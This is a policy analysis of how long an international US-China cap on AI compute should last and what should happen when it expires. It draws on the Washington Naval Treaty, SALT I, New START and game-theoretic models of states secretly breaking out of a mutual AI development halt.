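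Those who think China could build faster usually point first to electricity and state authority. Anthropic's paper warned that the grid could hold back American AI from about 2028, while Chinese officials have the incentive and authority to speed up priority projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie call the American lead "fragile" for similar reasons, although they note that China already has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes China as "privileged in long timelines". All of these sources discuss open competition rather than the end of a treaty. Anthropic and the Carnegie researchers were also urging Washington to build faster, which gave them a reason to emphasize Chinese strengths.

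The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly talking about different dates. A shortage of chips limits China now, and a shortage of electricity may limit the United States in a few years. A five-year cap would give the United States time to connect new power plants to the grid, and would give China time to expand its memory factories and perhaps learn to make advanced chip-printing machines.

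But they would not have the same incentive to do so. American companies build capacity to sell compute. If a treaty froze the national total, they would have few customers for new chips, and their suppliers might close production lines. Beijing, by contrast, can pay for factories that have no customers yet.

In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2026 level throughout the cap, the American share of it would be about 17 million a year, so the two countries could be adding compute at similar rates when the cap ended. China would still be behind in installed compute, and Google's chips would add to the American total. For China to overtake the United States quickly, its factories would have to do very well and American capacity would have to stagnate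 or shrink. This is possible under a long freeze on national totals, but current trends do not suggest it.

Without a cap, the compute gap between the United States and China in 2030 depends heavily on American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the American advantage falls from a peak of sevenfold in 2027 to fivefold or threefold in 2030, depending on how well China's chip factories do. If Washington enforces strict controls, the advantage in 2030 ranges from fivefold to seventeenfold.

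In all of these scenarios, the United States has at least three times as much compute as China in 2030, and it can add more as soon as a cap ends. China therefore has good reason to ask for protection against an American surge.

### What happened when the naval limits expired

Similar limits, on warships, expired in 1936. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan was allowed 315,000 tons of battleships, while the United States and Britain were allowed 525,000 tons each. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies, and barred them from starting new battleships until the end of 1936.

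Under Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, the limits would last until December 31, 1936, and continue after that unless a party had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, two days before the deadline. One country's notice was enough to end the treaty for all five. The London limits ended on the same day under Article 23 of the London treaty, though its rules on submarine warfare had no end date. Japan wanted the same ceiling as the United States and Britain, and when they refused, it walked out of the talks on a replacement treaty in January 1936.

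By the end of 1936, Japan had used more of its allowance than the United States had. The US Navy had about 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers in service out of a permitted 135,000, with three more under construction. Japan had declared about 68,000 tons of carriers out of a permitted 81,000 and had built all 12 of the heavy cruisers its quota allowed. Congress did not authorize construction up to the full treaty limits until March 1934.

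Japan had also prepared for the day the limits ended. Its naval staff asked for designs for a giant battleship in October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice. Japanese yards built submarine tenders that they could convert into aircraft carriers, and three of them became carriers between 1940 and 1942. The four Mogami-class cruisers had guns small enough for the ships to count as light cruisers under the London treaty, and the navy replaced those guns with 8-inch ones after the treaty lapsed.

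The old Japanese battleship Hiei was the naval equivalent of a stored chip. The London treaty let Japan keep her for training if it removed some of her guns, armor and boilers. After the treaty expired, Japan rebuilt her as a full battleship, and she returned to the fleet in January 1940. Britain and the United States each kept a training ship on similar terms, but neither restored its ship to front-line service.

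Britain started fastest, laying the keels of two battleships on January 1, 1937, the day after the naval treaties expired. But British industry had built so few heavy warships under the treaties that it was short of armor plate, and the navy had to order some from Czechoslovakia. A compute cap could similarly weaken suppliers of chips and electrical equipment if they made no sales for several years.

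The United States won the building race by a wide margin. The table counts ships that entered service between January 1937 and August 1945.

| Navy | Battleships and battlecruisers at the end of 1936 | First new battleship begun | New battleships completed | New large carriers completed, excluding conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | October 1937 | 10 | 21 |
| Britain | 15 | January 1937 | 5 | 7 |
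| Japan | 9, plus the Hiei | November 1937 | 2 | 8 |

The treaties had therefore held back the United States more than Japan, even though it was Japan that objected to them. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted the ratio in 1922 partly because he doubted that Japan could afford a race with American industry. His successors gave up a limit on a rival that could build far more than Japan could. On current chip figures, China would risk the same mistake by pressing for an early end to a cap. If China solved its memory and chip-printing problems during the term, the advantage would shift to China because it has the larger electricity supply.

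Japan's preparations still gave it a temporary advantage. In December 1941, almost five years after the limits ended, it had six large carriers, while the United States had three in the Pacific. Congress did not pass its largest naval expansion, an increase of about 70 percent, until July 1940. The first carrier of the Essex class, which made up most of the American wartime total, entered service on the last day of 1942.

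American industry had time to recover because battleships and large carriers took years to build, so Japan could not finish many before the United States responded. Data centers take less time to build. In a hypothetical case in which China catches up in 12 months, a Congress that waited as long as it did after 1936 would act two and a half years after China had caught up.

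## Choosing how long the cap should last

Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of agreements from the United Nations treaty collection and found that the typical one has a fixed term. Fixed terms appeared in more than 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. About half of security treaties have fixed terms, which average five years, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*, a book on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that cites her work. Finke's proposed AI agreement would also last five years.

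The average length is a poor guide for a compute cap, because the right length depends on how the two countries would use the time. A short term lets them correct a badly set limit sooner, while a long one leaves them fewer negotiations to prepare for. If computing power keeps growing while AI development stands still, cheating in secret gets easier every month.

### The case for a short term

Koremenos explains treaty end dates mainly by uncertainty. Negotiators may know who gains from a treaty this year but not who will gain in ten years, and a government that fears losing out later may refuse to sign a permanent one. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) argues that an end date can therefore make a promise more reliable, since each party can expect to benefit from complying throughout the term.

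One of her examples is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia dominated the trade and wanted to keep their shares fixed. Many African countries were growing more coffee every year and wanted shares that could change. They settled the dispute with a limited term and a promise to renegotiate. Every member could accept the first quotas for a few years, and the members changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Over that time Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

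A freeze on national compute would probably cause a similar dispute, though Koremenos does not discuss AI. The country with the larger stock would want its share to last, and the country that expected to grow faster would want an early chance to renegotiate. Which side each country took would depend on the date. On current figures, the United States would outbuild China until about 2030, so it would give up more growth than China in a freeze from 2028 to 2030. By 2033 or 2035, Chinese memory and chip factories might be ready. If China expected this, it would want the freeze to end then, while the United States would want it to continue. Neither can be sure of the forecast, so both have a reason to prefer a short first term.

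*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), an earlier paper by Koremenos, turns this reasoning into a formal model. The parties do not know at first how an agreement will divide the gains, so they learn by living under it and then renegotiate. A limited term is worth more when they start out more uncertain, and less when there is a lot of noise, because they then learn little from experience. Noise here means changes in the outcome that the agreement did not cause. A compute cap would probably be a noisy case. If Chinese models caught up with American ones in the third year, the cause might be the cap, stolen algorithms or a good idea at one company, and two more years of data might not settle the question.

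Koremenos tested part of this theory in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) and found that governments use fixed terms more often where uncertainty is greater. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (2018), Haftel and Thompson argue that governments renegotiate investment treaties after learning what their commitments mean in practice. Both papers offer evidence about when governments choose flexibility, but they do not show that treaties with end dates achieve more than permanent ones.

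AI has plenty of uncertainty of this kind, because better training methods would weaken a fixed limit every year by an amount negotiators cannot predict. A limit set for ten years might do little to constrain AI development by the end.

Politicians also find a short commitment easier to approve. Koremenos thinks the United States would quite likely have stayed out of the coffee agreement if it had been permanent. The US government disliked interfering with markets, but it was willing to accept temporary quotas because it feared that unstable prices would ruin its Latin American neighbors during the Cold War. An American president could present a two-year compute cap as an experiment, and so could a Chinese leader who did not want to be seen accepting second place permanently.

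### The case for a long term

Governments have a reason to prepare for each new negotiation, and their preparations can do harm. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes this problem in climate treaties, where countries negotiate limits on emissions but decide for themselves how much to invest in green technology. Suppose Denmark has built wind farms and its neighbor has not. Denmark can cut emissions cheaply, so other countries ask it to cut more, while its neighbor cites its high costs and gets a larger allowance. Countries that expect this build fewer wind farms before the talks, which economists call the hold-up problem.

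In Harstad's model, a series of short agreements can leave every country worse off than no agreement at all. This is more likely when there are many countries and when the technology is expensive and long-lasting. A longer term helps because countries have time to invest and benefit before they bargain again. But *Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) shows that countries again have less reason to invest toward the end of the term. Harstad's remedy is to make short agreements stricter, since a country with a tight emissions limit needs the new technology more.

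In Harstad's model, the best length for a commitment is shorter when the future is harder to predict and longer when the hold-up problem is worse. He also thinks there are better ways to update a treaty than letting it expire. In *Designing Climate Treaties*, a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, he recommends commitments that stay in force until all the parties accept a change.

Applying this to compute takes some care, because two kinds of investment matter and they have opposite effects on a country's bargaining position. Safety research and efficient software resemble wind farms, since they make a low limit easier to live with. If a country does well with few chips, the other side may ask it to accept a lower limit, so it has a reason to neglect such work or hide it. Chip factories and power stations strengthen a country's position, because a government that could double its compute within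 a year of expiry has less to fear from failed talks and can demand more. This second effect is missing from Harstad's model, in which investing does not improve a country's position relative to the others if the talks fail.

Frequent renegotiation of a compute cap would therefore probably lead governments to do too little work that makes restraint easier and too much construction that makes expiry dangerous. Over fifteen years, each government would have three negotiations to prepare for by building if terms lasted five years, but only one if a single term lasted all fifteen. China can put state money into factories before a negotiation more easily than the United States can, so frequent talks favor China in this respect.

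A long term also gives companies more certainty. A builder who knows the cap will hold until 2040 can turn to other work, whereas one who expects it to expire in 2030 may keep buying land and turbines. A long term therefore makes a surge less likely, but it would also do more damage to American suppliers, which depend on sales more than China's subsidized factories do.

The length of the term can also affect who joins. Harstad and the economist Marco Battaglini found that a small group of members prefers a short climate agreement, because it hopes that others will join the next one. But a short agreement reduces investment in green technology, which also hurts the countries that stayed out. A country that expects a short agreement if it stays out therefore has a reason to join. This works only if the members choose the length after they know who has joined.

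The United States and China could try the same thing with a country such as Malaysia, which hosts data centers that Chinese companies use. They could offer a long cap if Malaysia joined and a short one if it did not. The incentive would be weaker than in climate talks, since a country that earns money from hosting chips might be happy to see the cap end early.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

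A cap also has to last without giving either side a good opportunity to cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Gan assumes one country is six months behind the other and asks how long both would comply if either could secretly resume development.

The follower gains ground through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. Suppose the gap is 100 points, and the follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research plus 13.3 percent of whatever gap remains. It starts out gaining almost 17 points a month, and at that speed it would draw level with a halted leader in six months. But once the gap is down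 to 50 points, it gains only 10 a month, and near the end little more than 3.4. Gan's formula gives the total time:

ln(1 + 13.3 ÷ 3.4) ÷ 0.133 ≈ 12 months

If the leader halts with a six-month lead, the follower therefore takes about a year to catch up. A follower that relied only on its own research, at a constant speed, would catch up in six months. Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI systems that speed up research, and he sets its inputs so that catching up still takes 12 months. This implies that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

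If the United States is the leader, it can halt for longer than its lead alone suggests before the follower catches up, especially if it protects its algorithms. Halving the rate at which algorithms diffuse to the follower raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, raises it to 13.5 months.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

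During a mutual halt, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a developer needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, so the speed at which either country could resume research doubles every year. A secret program that starts in the second year has more chips than one that starts on the first day, so it closes the same gap sooner.

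The leader has a shorter response window if the follower starts a secret project later in the halt. This window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. Suppose inspectors take ten months to find a secret project. If it starts on the first day of the halt, they find it two months before the follower catches up. If it starts a year later, the follower overtakes the leader after 8.6 months, before the inspectors find it.

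Better monitoring can make up for a shorter window, but it costs money. To find out when it stops being worthwhile, Gan gives each outcome a value, in arbitrary units that are the same for both countries. If both comply, each gets 2.5. If one secretly advances and the other does not respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other country 0.6. If both race, each gets 1.0. When inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country resumes development and both race.

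A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. It has no reason to try if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. When the window is half as long, inspectors must search twice as intensively to have the same chance of catching a cheater in time. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

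For an agreement to hold, each country's gain from cooperation must at least cover the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating. For Gan's example, the condition is:

0.383 ÷ response window ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27

The left side is the monitoring needed, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret program. The 0.383 comes from the 32 percent chance of detection. The right side is the most monitoring that either country will buy when a unit costs 27. The two sides are equal when the window is 6.9 months. If the leader can restart at once, the window equals the catch-up time, which falls to 6.9 months when the halt has lasted 18.9 months.

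| Months into the halt | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

The 32 percent detection threshold would worry a defense ministry because, although it would deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 10 percent takes about six times as much monitoring, which in his example would, from the first day, cost more than cooperation is worth.

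### How far the date moves

Gan recalculates the last month in which cooperation can hold under different assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never possible |
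| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Near-equal rivals have less time because the follower can catch up through its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would still make an agreement possible in this case. If the two countries' models are already equal, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so the result depends on how large a lead must be before the other side cannot recover.

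China may be closer to this case than Gan's main example suggests. By Epoch AI's figures, China has about a seventh of America's compute. If the same ratio held for research compute, then under Gan's assumptions China's own research would run at about 37 percent of America's speed, compared with 13 percent in his main example. His results for similar cases imply that cooperation would then end between month 2.5 and month 8. This is a rough inference, because Chinese companies may use a different share of their chips for research, and many of those chips perform worse than their specifications suggest.

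Under a matched safety research term, the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. This makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable, so breaking out becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. The window they need falls from 6.9 months to 5.4.

China also has reason to worry about how long the cap lasts. In the main example, Gan assumes that China, as the follower, would always have 12 months to respond to a secret American program. But American compute grows during the halt too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the United States a decisive lead, China would lose its window to respond before the United States does, and cooperation would end at month 12.4. Chinese negotiators would then have at least as much reason as American ones to demand inspections that improve over time.

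These dates are not forecasts. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) takes the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates, and notes that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Chip sales have recently doubled only about every nine months, and this slower growth would give the two countries more time. Gan chose the values of the outcomes himself, and he says there is no evidence to base the main ones on.

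The results also depend on how dangerous the two governments think a race would be. In the main example, a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan also tries the higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe about 80 percent of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible until safety research has reduced the danger. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

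Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the halted leader. But even if the leader waits until the halt's scheduled end at month 36, it then retakes the lead and is the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it before then, perhaps for a military advantage.

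### What the model implies for a compute cap

In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks because compute grows during the halt. A cap on each country's total installed compute would stop legal growth, so the catch-up time would stay at about 12 months or a little more. Gan does not model such a cap, but this follows from his model. If the treaty limits only individual training runs, companies can keep adding chips, and the time available to respond keeps shrinking. A per-run cap therefore needs a shorter term or inspections that get faster every year.

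Even a cap on the total would probably only slow the shrinking of the response window, because hidden chips and better training methods would still shorten it. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed stock of chips would become three times as useful each year, which is close to the fourfold annual growth in compute that Gan assumes. A longer treaty would therefore have a greater need for restrictions on research like those in Scher and colleagues' draft.

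The end date can also discourage secret cheating. A follower that cheats needs time to overtake the leader. If the halt is due to end before then, the leader restarts on schedule while still ahead, though its lead may have narrowed. In Gan's main example, a halt of a year or less never gives the follower enough time.

A longer halt can have a dangerous period in the middle. In Gan's 36-month example, monitoring is affordable until month 18.9, but the approaching end date protects the leader only from month 31.8. Neither protects the leader for the nearly 13 months in between. The longest halt without such a period would last about 26 months: 18.9 months of affordable monitoring plus the 6.9 months the follower would then need to catch up. Gan does not calculate this figure, and its accuracy depends on his inputs. On the same assumptions, the five-year pause in Plan A would leave a dangerous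 period of more than three years, unless cheaper monitoring or matched safety research shortened it.

But a nearby end date also encourages both countries to prepare for it openly. Unless the treaty forbids it, they could order chips and build data centers to use once the cap expires, much as Japan designed new battleships before the naval limits expired. With one-year terms, expiry would never be more than a year away, so companies would have little reason to stop preparing. Gan's model doesn't include this effect, because its compute grows at the same rate whatever the two countries expect.

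### A five-year freeze at unequal numbers

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range nuclear missiles, which allowed one side more missiles than the other. This Interim Agreement came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The figures in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

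| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, base level | 656 | 740 |
| On submarines, maximum | 710 | 950 |

Either side could exceed its base level of submarine launchers only by dismantling older launchers. The official commentary reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes the freeze as essentially a "holding action" to provide time for further talks. The freeze suited the United States in one respect, because the Soviet Union was building land-based launchers at the time and the United States was not. The Soviet Union could finish the ones it had begun but could not start more.

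The United States could also accept lower numbers because the agreement did not limit the weapons in which it led. According to *SALT Treaties*, it had more warheads, and by 1972 it had begun to deploy missiles that carried several each. A compute cap that limited the number of chips but not their speed would leave a similar gap, which would favor whichever country had the better chips.

Senator Henry Jackson objected that this advantage would not last. "You cannot freeze technology," he said (Congressional Record, 1972), and he argued that technology could not substitute for numbers in a permanent treaty. Congress approved the Interim Agreement in *Public Law 92-448* (1972) but added the Jackson Amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. In 1974, the two countries' leaders agreed in Vladivostok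 that the next treaty would set equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers.

Congress accepted for five years what it would not have accepted permanently. China would be in Jackson's position if a compute cap froze both countries at their present levels. Beijing might agree to a lower ceiling for a short term, but it would probably demand equal ceilings in the next treaty and might want that promise in writing from the start. If the United States accepted, it would get a guaranteed lead for a few years in exchange for giving it up later.

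The deadline put pressure on the negotiators, but they still missed it. The United States also warned in 1972 that it might have grounds to leave the separate treaty on missile defenses if there was no fuller agreement within five years. One American negotiating paper, the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, allowed cruise missiles and a disputed Soviet bomber to go without limits for the time being, to help reach a further agreement before the freeze expired on October 3, 1977. In May 1977, the two foreign ministers were still arguing over the format. They settled on a long treaty with an additional protocol, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet side wanted the treaty to last until 1985.

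The freeze expired before the negotiators finished. On September 23, 1977, the United States announced that it would keep to the limits while the talks continued if the Soviet Union did the same, and Moscow made a similar announcement two days later, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. The talks produced the next treaty, SALT II, in 1979, more than six years after they began. The United States never ratified it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, and the United States did not renounce the treaty's limits until 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

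Some kind of limit therefore lasted about 14 years, though the two countries had agreed to only five. Satellites made this easier. The Interim Agreement relied on each side's own means of observation, so both could still count missile silos after it expired. A compute cap would be harder to continue informally, because satellites can find a large data center but cannot count the chips inside it. Inspectors would need a new agreement to stay after the cap expired.

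## Deciding whether the cap lapses or continues at the end of its term

The SALT I agreement had no rule for continuing past its term, so either government could have let the limits end in October 1977. A compute cap with an end date needs a default rule for what happens if the two governments do nothing or cannot agree. The cap could lapse unless both renew it, or continue unless one objects. The treaty could also permit a single extension, or leave the decision to a review conference.

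### Who holds the veto

Suppose a cap ends on December 31, 2032, and five more years of it would leave Country A 10 units better off and Country B 2 units worse off. If the cap lapses unless both countries agree to renew it, B can refuse. A then has to offer B something worth at least 2 units, such as access to chips or lower tariffs, and would be willing to give up to 10. If they split the net gain of 8 evenly, A gives B concessions worth 6, and each country ends up 4 units better off than if the cap had lapsed.

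Now suppose the cap continues until both agree to end it, as in Scher and colleagues' draft. B would have to pay A at least 10 to agree to end the cap, but ending it is worth only 2 to B. The cap therefore continues, and A gains 10 while B loses 2. The limit on compute is the same under both rules, but B ends up 6 units worse off under the second.

This assumes that the two governments can offer each other something in return for concessions. If they cannot, perhaps because Congress will not allow the chip sales China wants, the default alone determines the outcome, so the cap ends under the first rule and continues under the second.

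A cap that continues unless one country objects falls in between. B can still end it, but only by announcing its objection, so other governments will know whom to blame. If the blame does B 1 unit of harm, the amount A must give B for renewal falls from 6 units to 5.5. If it does more than 2 units of harm, B would be worse off objecting than staying in, so A can ignore B's threat to object and give nothing. The Washington Naval Treaty had a rule of this kind, and Japan gave notice in 1934 despite the prospect of blame.

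If the treaty permits only one extension, either country can block it. Once that extension has been used, the two countries need an amendment or a new treaty to continue the cap. In the United States, a treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators could then end the cap by voting no. A country that wants the cap to end can therefore agree to the extension and wait for it to expire, which avoids the blame for refusing it.

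The voting rule is the most important part of a review conference. In a treaty between two countries, a majority requires both, so a conference changes little unless the text also says what happens if they deadlock. In a larger treaty, a majority can overrule a great power. If China and the 32 NATO members in Finke's agreement voted on renewal by majority, 17 votes would be enough, and China would have one. China would surely insist on a rule that required its consent.

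| Rule at the end of the term | If nobody acts | Who can block what | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse unless both agree | The cap ends | Either country can block renewal | The country that would do better without the cap |
| Continue unless one objects | The cap continues | Either country can end it by objecting openly | The same country, but less so, because it takes the blame |
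| One permitted extension | The cap ends | Either country can block the extension; later, 34 US senators can block a new treaty | The country that can afford to wait |
| Majority vote at a conference | Depends on the text | With two parties, either can block a decision; with many, no single country can | The largest bloc |
| Continue until both agree to end it | The cap continues | Either country can block the ending | The country that gains from the cap |

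Which country is B depends on the expiry date. A lapse rule would probably give Washington the stronger position if the cap expired in 2030, but by 2035 it might favor Beijing. An American negotiator who wants a lapse rule to keep Washington's options open could therefore be giving Beijing a veto over renewal that Beijing will value more than Washington does.

A government can also use its veto to demand something unrelated to AI. In 2024, China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. When a compute cap expires, Beijing could ask for concessions on Taiwan and Washington for rare earths.

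### New START, a treaty with one extension

The most important recent test of the lapse rule was the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, Knox (2026) counts it as the eighth such agreement between Washington and Moscow since 1972.

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers in total, whether deployed or not. The treaty gave them seven years to reach these limits (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *New START Treaty*). The limit of 800 protected against breakout by keeping either side from holding a large reserve of launchers. But the treaty did not limit warheads in storage, and both countries kept hundreds that they could put back on their missiles.

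The US Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The treaty took effect on February 5, 2011, for a ten-year term. It would then expire unless both governments agreed to extend it by up to five years.

New START's first expiry date nearly passed without an agreement. The Trump administration had few serious discussions with Russia until the last months of 2020, when it offered a short extension in return for new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. It could demand this because the treaty would lapse unless both countries agreed to extend it. Russia refused, and Joe Biden took office with about two weeks left. On February 3, 2021, his administration agreed to the full five-year extension in the hope of preventing an arms race, despite its anger over the imprisonment of the Russian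 opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Tandon, 2021, *U.S. Extends New START Nuclear Treaty With Russia as Rifts Rise*).

Biden did not need a new Senate vote to extend New START, because senators had approved the extension clause when they approved the treaty in 2010. The two governments only had to exchange diplomatic notes, although Russia also sought its parliament's approval, which took a day. If a compute cap with China had a similar clause, a president would not have to win 67 Senate votes a second time to extend it.

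But the clause allowed only one extension, and the parties had already used it, as DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in a February 2026 speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Extending New START again would have required an amendment approved by the Senate.

### How New START ran out

On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so none took place during the five-year extension. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks would have to include France and Britain. Russia stopped sharing data about its forces, and the United States did the same in response.

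Russia nevertheless said it would respect the numerical limits, and it seems to have nearly done so. The State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year. American analysts had to judge this from satellites and other intelligence.

The treaty's term kept running during the suspension. If a five-year compute cap were suspended in the same way after two years, the parties would get only two years of inspected limits. Drafters could extend the term by the length of any suspension, but a country that had suspended the cap because the other side was cheating would not want to stay in it longer.

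Both governments passed up chances to negotiate a successor to New START. The United States proposed talks without preconditions in 2023, and Russia turned them down that December (Flatoff and Kimball, 2024, *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*). On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for one year after it expired, without inspections or data exchange, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied.

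In New START's last days, American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed observing the treaty's limits for another six months while they negotiated. They had agreed on nothing when it expired on February 5, 2026. Trump wrote on social media that day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

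Because New START lapsed by default, Trump could let the last limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals expire by leaving a letter unanswered for four months. If the treaty had continued unless one side objected, he would have had to end the limits by a formal act. Devyatkin (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favors military restraint, quotes a Russian description of the American silence as "complete indifference".

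### What the two countries have done since

Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on February 11 that Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to think Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. Six days later, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw denied any informal understanding, saying "I know of no such agreement," according to RFE/RL. This arrangement is weaker than the public pledges by both sides that kept the SALT I limits in effect.

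Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia had about 1,796 strategic warheads deployed and another 810 in storage as of March 2026. They thought Russia was still below the treaty's limits. The deployed figure is above the limit of 1,550, but it includes all the weapons kept at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The United States had about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles and 300 at domestic bomber bases, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026).

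Each country could add to these numbers without building new warheads. The table combines estimates from the Federation of American Scientists with what Kristensen and colleagues say about Russian timing.

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more, over several years | About 400 more, over several years |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 more, over many months | 200 to 300 more, over months |
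| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available, within days or weeks | Hundreds of weapons, within hours or days |

If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists considers that very unlikely. Doing so would take staff and money away from weapons programs that are already late, and it would leave submarine crews with fewer options, since every missile they fired would carry the maximum number of warheads.

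Analysts disagree about which side would gain from such a race. The table suggests that the United States has more room to expand on submarines. But Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if Washington ignored Putin's offer and started adding warheads.

The United States has kept open the option of deploying more warheads. DiNanno mentioned the stored warheads in his Geneva speech and said the president could decide to draw on them. In March, the US military tested a Minuteman III land-based missile with two warheads, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026). The 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs carry one each. Congress had already provided $62 million toward reopening submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START. A Russian envoy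 said in July that Washington had let the treaty end so that it could use this spare capacity, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in blaming the United States.

The better treaty that Trump wanted is no closer. In August, six months after the old treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source who said there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

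Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Their joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" but contains no limits. The leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of December, the United States was not negotiating with Russia or China in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

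Letting the limits expire has not so far led either government to negotiate, though ten months is a short time in arms control and the war in Ukraine would have made any negotiation difficult. An American or Chinese leader who let a compute cap lapse in the hope of a better one would be taking the same risk, and computing power grows much faster than nuclear arsenals.

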